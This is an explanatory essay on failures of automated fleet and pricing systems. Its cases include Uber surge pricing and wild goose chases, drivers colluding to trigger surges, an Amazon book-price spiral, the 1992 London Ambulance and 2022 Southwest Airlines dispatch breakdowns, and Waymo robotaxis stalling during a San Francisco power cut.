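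At any moment, a ride-hailing driver is idle, on the way to pick someone up, or carrying a passenger. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, use this to work out how many trips a fleet can provide:

trips per minute = (all drivers − idle drivers) / (trip time + pick-up time)

The top of the fraction is the number of busy drivers, and the bottom is how many minutes each trip keeps a driver busy. Idle drivers keep pick-ups short, because the nearest one is likely to be closer when there are more of them. If idle cars are spread evenly over a city and drive in straight lines at a steady speed, cutting their number to a quarter doubles the average pick-up time.

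Suppose a city has 1,000 drivers, the average trip takes 15 minutes, and pick-ups take three minutes when 400 drivers are idle.

| Idle drivers | Pick-up time (minutes) | Drivers on the way to a pick-up | Drivers carrying passengers | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 144 | 5 | 214 | 642 | 2,568 |
| 36 | 10 | 386 | 578 | 2,314 |
| 16 | 15 | 492 | 492 | 1,968 |

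Putting idle drivers to work increases the number of trips at first. But once pick-ups take longer than about five and a half minutes, the extra time spent driving empty cars outweighs the gain. With only 16 idle drivers, the fleet provides slightly fewer trips than it did with 400, and riders wait five times as long.

Castillo and colleagues call this a wild goose chase. It starts when a rush of requests uses up the idle cars nearby. The app still gives each new rider the nearest idle car, even if it is across the city. The long drive keeps that car busy, so fewer cars are idle when the next request arrives, and the next pick-up takes even longer.

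Drivers also earn less, because they complete fewer trips. In the example, each driver completes about 2.6 trips an hour when pick-ups take five minutes, and just under two when they take 15. Some drivers may then go home. If 200 leave and pick-ups still take 15 minutes, the fleet can provide only about 1,570 trips an hour.

A higher fare can break this loop by reducing requests until more drivers are idle. Cutting the fare during a wild goose chase makes the loop worse by attracting more requests to a fleet that is already wasting time. Completed trips then fall, whereas a price cut normally increases sales.

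Taxis that people hail in the street don't have this problem. The trip starts as soon as the taxi stops, so during a shortage people wait, but drivers don't cross the city to reach them. In normal conditions, though, ride-hailing uses drivers' time better. Castillo and colleagues cite a comparison by the economists Cramer and Krueger, in which the share of working time spent carrying passengers was roughly 40% higher for Uber drivers than for taxi drivers. If taxi drivers had a passenger for 30 minutes of each hour, Uber drivers would have one for about 42.

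### How bad are fares that are too low?

Castillo and colleagues looked for wild goose chases in Uber's records for Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. They divided the records into half-hour periods and compared periods with similar numbers of drivers. The number of completed trips fell once pick-ups took longer than about five minutes, especially when few drivers were working.

They also measured the ratio of idle drivers to drivers on their way to a pick-up. In their model, a wild goose chase starts when this ratio falls below a threshold between a quarter and a half. The ratio was below a half in 11.4% of the periods and below a quarter in 1.4%. As it fell towards a half, riders began to cancel much more often. Uber raised fares sharply only when the ratio was below about 0.3, after service had already deteriorated.

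These records fit the theory but don't fully establish that long pick-ups caused the loss of trips. Snow or a traffic jam could both lengthen pick-ups and slow each trip, and comparing periods with the same number of drivers would not remove that effect.

Castillo and colleagues fitted their model to the Manhattan data to estimate the harm from wrong prices. They defined welfare as the value of trips to riders minus the cost of drivers' time. Setting fares 30% above the best level reduced welfare by less than 4%, while setting them 30% below reduced it by 41%.

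A company that has to charge the same fare all week should therefore choose a high one. In the model, the best fixed fare was higher than the best variable fare in all but seven of the daytime and evening hours studied. Surge pricing mostly let the company charge less at quiet times. In a comparison of just two hours of the day, the best fare for 6–7 p.m. was only 3% above the best fixed fare, while the best fare for 11 a.m. to noon was 38% below it. If the company charged the average of those two fares in both hours, the evening market would enter a wild goose chase and total welfare would fall by 17%. For street taxis, the same mistake would reduce it by 0.3%.

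These figures assume that Uber tries to maximize welfare rather than profit. They also depend on how riders respond to higher fares, which Castillo and colleagues took from studies of price changes that typically lasted a few minutes. People have more alternatives when they know about a price in advance, so they may respond to it more strongly.

The researchers had ties to Uber too. Knoepfle worked there, the company supplied the data, and Uber's research site lists a 2018 version of the paper. Weyl worked at Microsoft. The journal version, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025), again concludes that high demand can cause wild goose chases and that surge pricing prevents them better than changes to the matching algorithm do.

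Surge pricing has a much smaller advantage over a well-chosen fixed fare. Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, also used Uber data and compared surge pricing with a fixed fare whose level Uber could choose. Surge pricing increased total welfare by an estimated 2.15% of the company's gross revenue, or 43 cents on a $20 fare. Riders gained 3.57%, which implies drivers and Uber together lost about 1.4%. The 41% loss in the earlier model came from charging too little, and a company without surge pricing could avoid most of that loss by charging more all the time.

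A company can also avoid wild goose chases by limiting how far it sends cars to pick up riders. In the example with 1,000 drivers, limiting the average drive to a rider to about five minutes would keep the fleet near its maximum number of trips, though some riders would have to wait for a car to become free nearby. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) proposes using two distance limits to match riders to drivers, which rules out wild goose chases in its model.

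In 2017 Uber refused pick-ups longer than roughly 20 minutes, but it did not tighten the limit at busy times. Castillo and colleagues explain that riders like to see a car coming as soon as they request one, and that Uber's managers were reluctant to stop offering this. The collapse depends as much on the rule of sending a car immediately as on the fare. An ambulance service can run short of nearby vehicles in the same way, but it can't raise prices to reduce demand.

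### Do drivers chase high fares?

Surge pricing could also draw too many drivers to the same place. Suppose 20 riders are waiting outside a theatre and 100 drivers see a high fare there. If all 100 drivers go, 80 will find no riders, and the districts they left may run short of cars. This would resemble the routing app that sends every driver to the same empty road.

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015), in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, checked whether this happened. They created 43 Uber accounts and wrote a program that imitated the app and reported a fixed location for each account, in midtown Manhattan or downtown San Francisco. Every five seconds, each account received the current surge price, the expected wait and the positions of the eight nearest cars. The researchers collected about two weeks of data in each city in April and early May 2015, without ordering any rides. To test the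 method, they simulated it on records of New York taxi trips, where it detected 97% of the taxis.

Uber's fares were above normal 14% of the time in Manhattan and 57% of the time in San Francisco. They peaked at 2.8 times normal in Manhattan and 4.1 times in San Francisco, but most surges added no more than 50%. Uber divided each city into areas and recalculated fares in each area every five minutes. About 40% of surges lasted five minutes, another 20% lasted ten minutes, and fewer than 10% lasted more than 20 minutes.

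In April, many surges seemed to last less than a minute. Chen and colleagues found that random customers were briefly receiving the fare from the previous five minutes. They told Uber, whose engineers traced the error to a bug.

To study how drivers moved, the researchers compared times when all areas had the same surge level with times when one area's multiplier was at least 0.2 higher than its neighbours'. Slightly more cars came online in the expensive area. In one part of Manhattan, the share rose from 18% to 20%. But drivers did not clearly move towards high fares. When an area was more expensive than its neighbours, more cars than usual drove into it in three of the six cases studied, and fewer did in the other three. In five of the six, more cars left.

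Drivers had good reason not to chase a surge, since a driver ten minutes away would often arrive after it had ended. The clearest effect was on riders, who booked fewer cars in the expensive area, perhaps because many had learned to wait five minutes. In Times Square they could also save money 10–20% of the time by walking into a cheaper area while their car was on its way.

The researchers who ran the audit could not tell whether a car that disappeared from the app had picked up a passenger or its driver had logged off. Traffic around a busy theatre might also raise fares and keep drivers out. The results are evidence against large, rapid movements of drivers towards high fares in two city centres, but some drivers may still have planned their evenings around places where surges were common.

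Drivers respond more clearly over longer periods. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, found that the market settled after Uber raised fares instead of spiralling. Drivers' hourly earnings returned to about their old level within roughly two months. If fares rise by 10% and hourly earnings are unchanged, each driver must be completing about 9% fewer trips an hour. Riders got shorter waits, but these only partly made up for the higher fares. Hall and Knoepfle worked at Uber.

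Chen and colleagues' 2015 audit could rely on 43 accounts because accounts in the same place were normally shown the same price. A similar audit would be harder where fares and pay vary from trip to trip. Uber has since introduced "dynamic pricing" in the UK, under which its share of the fare also varies, so outsiders now need drivers' own records to track pay and Uber's share. Records of 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers show that pay fell and Uber's share rose after the change. This comparison can't prove that dynamic pricing was responsible, since the number of drivers or riders may have changed at the same time.

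### Logging off together

Drivers can also raise fares if many of them log off at once. The pricing program counts only logged-in drivers, so it detects a shortage even if the others are all sitting in a car park.

Mohlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, interviewed Uber drivers and read their online forums. They found drivers discussing plans to trigger surge pricing, including one who wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge" (quoted in Solman (2017), *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*). When another driver warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that the company already knew because it happened every week.

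The best-known case was at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, in 2019. Between 120 and 150 drivers gathered in a waiting area there, according to WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*. Several times a night they turned off their apps for a minute or two, then turned them back on when the fare was high enough. One driver said they did this five minutes before a plane landed, and that it added $10, $12 or sometimes $19 to the fare.

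The drivers told WJLA that their pay no longer covered their expenses. Uber replied that the behaviour was not widespread and that it had technical safeguards against it (Youn and Theodorou, 2019, *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*). Lyft threatened to remove drivers who took part.

Interviews and forum posts are good evidence that some drivers tried this, but weak evidence of how often it worked or how much it cost riders. Zalmanson said that only Uber could detect log-offs with near certainty. Chen and colleagues had found no collusion in their data, but they could not follow individual drivers because the app gave each car a new identifier whenever its driver logged in.

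In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence in Uber fares that drivers were causing price jumps. They recorded about 28 million price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas in June 2019. At Reagan National Airport, fares jumped repeatedly in the late evening, and the jumps did not track the number of seats on arriving planes. Fares followed similar patterns in several other places, including parts of Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and New York. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns do not prove drivers caused every jump.

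The lack of a link between fares and arriving planes is also slight evidence against the driver's story. If drivers logged off five minutes before planes landed, fares should have risen around landing times. At a busy airport, though, planes may land too often for this pattern to be visible.

Schröder and colleagues also used game theory to explain when drivers can earn more by logging off. In a simple version, two drivers wait for an average of 1.5 riders. The normal fare is $20, and it rises to $40 if neither driver is online.

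- If both stay online, each has a 75% chance of a $20 trip, worth $15 on average.
- If one logs off, the fare rises to $26.67. The driver who stayed online is sure of a trip at that fare. The other comes back with a 50% chance of one, worth $13.33.
- If both log off and return before the fare falls, each has a 75% chance of a $40 trip, worth $30.

A driver who logs off alone earns $13.33 instead of $15. If both have logged off, a driver who comes back early earns $26.67 instead of $30. Staying online and logging off together can therefore both last as habits, and which one drivers settle into depends on whether they trust each other. Trust may be easier for drivers who wait in the same car park every night.

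Lowering the maximum fare can undermine the drivers' plan or help it, depending on how riders respond to high fares. If the fare in this example could rise only to $30, a driver who came back early would get $23.33 instead of $22.50, and the plan would fail. But the example assumes that riders accept any fare. If high fares deter many riders, a cap can help the drivers by keeping the fare at a level that riders will still pay. Uber limited surge fares at Reagan National after the reports, and the later price records still show repeated jumps, now all the same height.

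The drivers relied on getting back online before the fare fell. Chen and colleagues had suggested, for other reasons, that Uber average its fares over time. This would probably make short log-offs less profitable. If the fare depended on the average number of drivers over the past 20 minutes, a two-minute absence would change that average by at most a tenth.

### Emergencies

Surge pricing has caused the most anger when people were trying to escape danger. Uber apologized and refunded riders after fares rose during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Sydney hostage crisis in 2014. On 12 April 2022, after a gunman attacked passengers on the New York subway, the city warned people to avoid the area around a Brooklyn station, and fares there jumped. Uber and Lyft then turned off surge pricing in that neighbourhood, Fortune (2022) reported. Fares also rose as people fled a shooting in Seattle, according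 to Salon's *Uber and Lyft price-gouge customers trying to flee Seattle shooting*.

In each case the program correctly detected a shortage, but the number of requests did not indicate that people were in danger. A human taxi dispatcher who had heard the news would have known this.

The usual arguments for surge pricing are weaker in an emergency. Few extra drivers will head towards a shooting within minutes, so a higher fare mainly determines who gets the cars already nearby. Castillo and colleagues argue that this is better than turning riders away at random, because the riders who value a trip most will pay for it. But a wealthy person on the way to dinner may outbid a frightened person with little money.

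Turning off surge pricing does not add cars. If everyone requests one at the normal fare, the app may start sending drivers from far away, which is how a wild goose chase begins. A company could instead charge riders the normal fare, pay drivers a bonus from its own funds, and match riders only with nearby cars. Some people would still have to wait or find another way out, but drivers would waste less time.

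### The $23 million book

A member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book that was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91, plus $3.99 for shipping, according to *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, April 2011). The more expensive new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

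Adweek quotes the pattern Eisen found by checking the prices every day. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Each rule could make sense on its own. A seller who charges slightly less than the only competitor will probably get the next sale. A seller who charges 27% more may be hoping that buyers will pay extra for a better reputation, or may be listing a book they don't own and planning to buy the competitor's copy if an order comes in.

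Together, the rules multiplied both prices by the same amount every day:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Each price therefore rose by about 27% a day. At that rate, bordeebook's price would go from $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million in ten days. If it had started at $50, it would have taken about six weeks to pass $1 million and two more to pass $23 million. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reported that the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed and intervened.

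Prices keep rising if the product of the two sellers' multipliers is greater than 1. If both sellers had undercut each other by 1%, the product would have been about 0.98, and both prices would have fallen by 2% a day until one seller reached a minimum. Neither seller could have predicted the result from its own rule alone.

Nobody was coordinating these two programs, so they resembled the trading programs of the flash crash more than Uber's drivers, who all respond to one company's prices. The sellers' rules also ignored customers, so although the book presumably had no buyers at $1 million, neither rule would lower its price. But a surge price depends on how many people are still requesting rides, so it tends to fall as they give up.

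The price spiral did little harm, because anyone who wanted to read the book could buy a used copy for $35.54. If either program had capped the price at $500, a spiral starting at $50 would have stopped within weeks. Either seller could easily have chosen that cap without knowing anything about the other's program, because an old biology book was clearly not worth more than $500.

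## Why do automated dispatch systems lose control of a fleet?

A dispatch program chooses vehicles using a stored record of where each one is and whether it is free. If the record is out of date, the program gives bad orders, and staff then have to correct both the orders and the record. When errors appear faster than staff can correct them, the record keeps getting worse. This happened at the London Ambulance Service in October 1992 and at Southwest Airlines in December 2022, in both cases while the software was still running.

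### How one error leads to another

If an ambulance drops off its patient but the message reporting this never arrives, the program still lists the ambulance as busy and sends another from farther away to the next emergency nearby. The longer drive leaves the second ambulance's own area without cover. The worried caller rings again, and if nobody recognises the repeat call, the program sends a third ambulance to the same address.

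Whether staff can keep up with errors may depend on how many have already accumulated. Suppose ordinary faults make 40 records wrong every hour, staff can correct 60 an hour, and each record wrong at the start of an hour makes another record wrong during that hour. If 10 records are wrong at first, none will be wrong an hour later. If 30 are wrong at first, 40 will be wrong after one hour, 60 after two, 100 after three and 180 after four.

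By that point, even if no more ordinary faults occurred, the 180 wrong records would cause 180 new errors in the next hour, three times as many as staff could correct. To regain control, managers would have to stop relying on the record or give fewer orders based on it.

### London, October 1992

In the months before the full launch, London's ambulance service used only part of its new computer system. Call-takers typed in the details of each emergency, and the computer printed them out. Each allocator covered one part of the city, as with the paper system. Allocators worked with a radio operator and could correct a vehicle's record by hand and override the program's choice of ambulance.

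At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October, managers took away the paper records and made staff use only the ambulances that the program proposed. If the program found an ambulance within 11 minutes of the patient, some call-takers could send it without consulting an allocator. Allocators now covered all of London and no longer worked beside the radio operators. Managers also told staff to use voice radio as little as possible.

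The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry found that the computer system worked the same way before and during the breakdown. This is good evidence that staff had been making up for its faults. But many working practices changed at once, so it is hard to tell which did the most damage.

The program got its information from a radio system that located vehicles and from buttons that crews pressed at each stage of a job. Both were unreliable. The radio system had black spots, and its channels became overloaded when shifts changed. Crews sometimes forgot a button in an emergency, or took a different vehicle from the one the program had assigned. During trials, an error in a formula had also made the program miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

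Managers blamed crews for deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of this, and thought it would have been just one of many causes.

Staff coped early on the first day, when there were few calls. As calls increased, the program sent several ambulances to some incidents and distant ambulances to others. If it failed to register a crew's button presses, it could put a call that already had an ambulance back on the waiting list. It also produced exception messages about problems for staff to resolve, such as a crew using the wrong vehicle.

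Unanswered exception messages generated more messages. The growing queue slowed the computer, and messages scrolled off the top of the screen, so staff could easily miss them. At one point someone cleared the queue to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

Other delays made the problem worse. When the program listed few ambulances as free, it had to search farther away, which took longer. Once an allocator selected an ambulance on the screen, no one else could use it, even if the allocator was still trying to contact the crew. Crews who had arrived late and faced angry people may have become less careful about pressing the buttons. Callers rang back to ask where their ambulance was, so new emergency calls took longer to answer. On 26 October the average time to answer a call peaked at about ten minutes.

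Much of the apparent surge in demand was a result of the breakdown. The inquiry found that the service carried fewer patients than the October average on both days, and that calls were only 6% above average after adjusting for repeat calls. These findings count against the explanation that the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, gave Parliament two days after the launch, when she said that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the breakdown (Hansard, 1992).

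On the afternoon of 27 October, staff went back to the earlier arrangement. They still used the computer to take calls and look up addresses, but found an ambulance by contacting the station nearest the patient. Stations could again choose which ambulance to send, and staff could clear up misunderstandings by radio. Managers also added call-takers to each shift. These changes worked reasonably well for about a week.

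The second breakdown, on 4 November, had a different cause. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in some code that used a little memory every time the system sent out a vehicle and failed to free that memory afterwards. Shortly after 2 a.m. the memory ran out and the system froze. The backup server did not take over, because the contractor had set it up only for the paperless version of the system.

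Staff listened to recordings to make sure they had not lost any calls, then switched to paper and telephones. There was little disruption, partly because the service was quiet at that hour. A frozen system can also be easier to deal with than one that keeps sending plausible but wrong orders, because everyone can see that it has stopped.

### Did the London breakdown kill anyone?

Press reports at the time suggested the October breakdown might have led to 20 deaths, and a trade union said the untested computer had led directly to patients' deaths. *Safety failure*, a page on a University of Cambridge website, repeats the belief that about 20 people died.

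The inquiry did not support this figure. It said that coroners were responsible for deciding whether a late ambulance had caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and, according to the inquiry's information, had not blamed the ambulance service for a death in any of them. But the inquiry also said that the service had often responded too slowly over the years, and that the delays had caused patients and their families additional distress.

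### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Southwest lost track of its crews because flights changed faster than staff could update the crews' schedules. Between 21 December 2022 and 2 January 2023, it cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights, affecting over two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023).

The trouble began when a winter storm led Southwest to cancel almost all its flights in Denver for about a day and a half, and in Chicago for much of that time, according to its chief operating officer's written testimony to the US Senate, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023). A quarter of the airline's flight crews were based in those two cities. Crews generally worked three-day trips, so one cancellation could affect flights far from the storm. For example, a crew stuck in Denver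 on Thursday might also have been due to fly from Phoenix that evening and from Oakland on Friday.

Southwest rescheduled aircraft with one program and crews with another. Murray (2023), the president of the airline's pilots' union, testified at the same hearing that the aircraft program took little account of crews. It could therefore produce a plan that matched aircraft to passengers but had no pilots in the right place.

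Southwest normally cancelled flights in batches, well before departure, but as coordination between its departments broke down, it began cancelling flights frequently and at short notice. Each wave of cancellations could ruin the crew plans that schedulers had just made. In an update quoted by Fortune (2022), Watterson said that by late on 23 December, new disruption was "undoing all of the work" to get crews into position.

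Schedulers could not enter the changes quickly enough. Without up-to-date schedules, the crew software could no longer find crews for flights that lacked them. Staff turned to manual methods, which added to the disruption, according to Southwest Airlines' *December Disruption*. In an interview that Murray quotes, the airline's chief executive said the software had to solve problems that were "already in the past".

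Stranded crews could have corrected the record by phone, but Murray reported that they spent hours on hold, if they got through at all. Southwest warned passengers on its website that waits for customer service averaged more than two hours and had reached four hours, and callers heard a busy signal when the queue was full. The airline also sent some notices of flight changes only after the scheduled departure time.

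Southwest seems to have had enough pilots. According to Murray, between 1,000 and 2,500 of them travelled as passengers each day, and nearly all the cancelled flights had an assigned captain and first officer. These figures come from a union that was criticising management, but they fit Watterson's own explanation that the airline could not match its crews to flights.

On 26 December, Southwest decided to cut its daily departures from a holiday peak of about 4,000 to about 1,500, starting the next day, while it moved crews and aircraft into place (Southwest Airlines, 2023). Murray counted 517 flights without passengers during the crisis, many on routes where the airline had cancelled ordinary flights. Southwest returned to a normal schedule on 30 December.

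The smaller schedule meant fewer new changes and fewer flights that depended on wrong records. Murray thought the cut was too crude because it cancelled flights that the airline's records wrongly showed as having no crew, which separated more crews from their aircraft. The quick recovery suggests that the reset helped, but the weather had also improved. A more selective cut might have stranded fewer people.

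### Was the storm or the scheduling system to blame?

Watterson told the Senate Commerce Committee that the root cause was Southwest's poor preparation for winter, including too little equipment for de-icing aircraft. He said the crew software kept working but was overwhelmed. Murray blamed years of underinvestment in scheduling and said other airlines had used the same crew software during the storm without trouble.

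The storm explains the first cancellations much better than it explains why Southwest took much longer than its competitors to recover. A smaller crisis in October 2021 also points to the scheduling system. Murray testified that Southwest cancelled more than 2,200 flights that month after thunderstorms in Florida. A shortage of de-icing equipment is very unlikely to have caused those cancellations.

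Southwest later upgraded its crew software to help schedulers work through a backlog of broken schedules. It also trained extra staff to help the schedulers in a crisis and set clearer criteria for when managers should step in.

The Department of Transportation fined Southwest $140 million for failures in refunds, flight notices and telephone service. It made no finding on whether the airline had scheduled more flights than it could realistically operate. Southwest denied breaking any rules.

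Two years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) waived the last $11 million of Southwest's fine because the airline had spent $112.4 million on its control centre, including tools for getting crews and aircraft back on schedule. In the first nine months of 2025, Southwest ranked third of the ten largest US airlines for both punctuality and completing its flights, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The rankings mostly reflect ordinary days, so they are weak evidence that Southwest could now recover from a similar storm.

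### Regaining control

London's record was unreliable before the launch, and the program kept relying on it and sent ambulances to the wrong places. Southwest's main problem was that its crew program could not produce new assignments at all. Both failures jammed the telephone lines that could have helped fix them, because delayed ambulances led to repeat calls in London and broken schedules led crews to phone the schedulers at Southwest.

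An ambulance service can't cancel most of its work for three days, as Southwest did. London recovered by letting people closer to the ambulances make more of the decisions. Both recoveries depended on people in the field who could report where they were and use some judgment, and an empty driverless taxi has no such person aboard.

A fleet can also run out of nearby vehicles when its records are accurate, as happens in the "wild goose chases" of ride-hailing. Better tracking would not solve that problem, though it might have prevented much of the trouble in London.

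### Could staff still do the job by hand?

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can leave people unprepared to take over. Workers who mostly watch a machine lose practice at controlling the process. An experienced factory operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. Operators who take over also have to work out what has gone wrong. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that switching from watching to controlling takes time.

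Experienced allocators in London struggled on 26 October largely because they had lost their paper records and much of their contact with crews and colleagues. Staff had been choosing ambulances themselves until the launch, so London is a poor example of skills fading through disuse. The inquiry found "skills decay" in using the new system, because much of the training had taken place long before the launch and staff had forgotten some of it.

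At Southwest, the number of schedule changes seems to have mattered more than any loss of skill. The airline even brought in former schedulers to help with the phone calls, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. If 50 schedulers each take ten minutes to rebuild one crew's schedule, they can rebuild 300 an hour. They would need ten hours to recover from a wave of cancellations that disrupted 3,000 schedules. More practice might cut that to eight hours, but another wave could still arrive before they finished.

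Both cases better fit another of Bainbridge's arguments, that automating the easy parts of a job can make the rest harder. A program can handle thousands of routine decisions, so an organisation can take on more work than its staff could manage alone. When the program fails, the staff face all of that work at once, along with the errors it made.

In London, the paper method would now have to handle roughly twice as many calls as in 1992. The London Ambulance Service received 1.6 million calls a year, or about 4,400 a day, according to its *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017).

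More recent failures show that cities still need a manual fallback. In August 2024, a contractor in Washington, DC, who meant to change a few test devices changed every device by mistake, and the emergency dispatch system went down. Staff immediately switched to manual methods, according to FOX 5 DC's *DC addresses problems with 911 call center response following outage*. Around the same time, one emergency call went unanswered for 54 seconds before it ended. The centre's director blamed the long waits on a staff shortage and said the outage had not affected the telephones. A staff shortage also makes an outage harder to handle.

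Baltimore's dispatch system failed on 24 June 2025 while police officers were repeatedly asking for medics to treat a man in custody. The officers waited 40 minutes for medics, and the man later died, according to Belson's *CAD outage, confusion highlighted in Baltimore in-custody death*, which analysed hours of police and fire radio traffic. Dispatchers, officers and firefighters discussed the outage over the radio, and there was confusion about several calls. The recordings are good evidence that the outage disrupted communication, but they can't show whether the man would have survived if help had come sooner.

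## Why did whole robotaxi fleets stop at once?

Robotaxis mostly drive themselves, but many depend on a company's control centre when something unusual happens. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many of Waymo's cars requested help that its staff fell behind. In Wuhan, China, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in one evening in March 2026, reportedly because they had lost their connection to their operator's computers. In both cities, the stopped cars obstructed traffic.

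### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's paid robotaxi rides, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction until someone answers. The company introduced these checks out of caution when it first deployed its cars, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

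The trouble took hours to develop. Waymo detected some dark traffic lights as early as noon, and at first its cars crossed them without notable problems. At about 3 p.m. it began recalling cars to its depots because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for help rose well above normal, and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.

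It is unclear why requests surged when they did. The sun set shortly before 5 p.m., and the cars' software may have been less certain about junctions in the dark, but worsening traffic could also explain the surge.

Suspending rides did not clear the streets. The city received more reports of robotaxi trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. than at any other time. Cars returning to a depot presumably still had to cross dark junctions, and could get stuck waiting for an answer.

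Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's figures. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars, since 829 cars made the 1,593 stops, an average of just under two each.

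The 96% figure does not measure how long the cars were in the way. A car that waited two minutes and a car that waited an hour both count as driving on by themselves. Even if every stop had lasted two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours.

### Why the company and the city have different numbers

The city's transport agency replied to Waymo on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came from residents calling the city's information line, and a quarter mentioned more than one car.

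The 42 incidents and the 1,593 stops are consistent with each other. Waymo's cars recorded stops automatically, whether or not anybody noticed. The city recorded only reports that gave a specific location, and it combined several calls about the same blockage into one incident.

| What happened | Waymo's count | City's count |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars block a junction for half an hour and three people call | At least 5 | 1 |
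| The same, but nobody calls | At least 5 | 0 |
| One car gets stuck for three minutes on a quiet street | 1 | Probably 0 |

The city's figure is almost certainly too low. Its staff were busy with the emergency, and transport controllers heard about more blocked buses and trams than they wrote down. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, but the city found at least four such incidents.

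Waymo's figure could overstate the problem. The CPUC's definition covers stops where a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo argues that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. It says some cars were held up by ordinary congestion, erratic drivers or a stationary vehicle in front. This is plausible, and it would mean that dark traffic lights did not directly cause every stop. But the stationary vehicle may have been another Waymo waiting for an assistant, in which case the backlog still caused the stop indirectly.

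Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, that would be roughly one stop for every four or five crossings. The true rate must be lower, but outsiders can't calculate it without knowing where the stops happened. The city could not see the locations or durations of the stops because Waymo had asked the CPUC to keep its detailed reports confidential.

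Neither record measures how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused. Human drivers were also stuck at dark junctions, and the city says it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut.

### Waiting on the hotline

The best evidence of harm is in the fire department's dispatch records, which contain three cases in which a Waymo got in the way. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo blocking traffic, so they spent time moving it to make room for more crews. The surge in requests came hours later, so the backlog probably did not cause this blockage.

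At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance set out for a call near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

The third case was a fire near Grant Avenue, reported at 5:32 p.m. The city told robotaxi companies to avoid the area and repeated the message five minutes later, but a Waymo blocked the avenue and delayed a fire crew. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

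Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, the large majority of them unrelated to robotaxis. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

According to SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. City staff therefore had the most trouble reaching the company when its cars were blocking the most streets. The hotline had also failed earlier, during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

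At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote assistants it has for each car. People outside the company need that number to work out how large a surge its staff could handle, as in the earlier example of an imaginary fleet with 800 cars and 20 assistants.

Too few assistants may not be the whole explanation. Soon after the power cut, the legal scholar Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxi companies manage their queues badly, pointing to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Suppose three cars are waiting in one lane and the car at the front was the last to request help. If assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, they will first help the two cars behind, which won't be able to move and may then need help again. A system that treated the cars as a group would start with the one at the front. Waymo has since said it is setting up a way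 to prioritise problems.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

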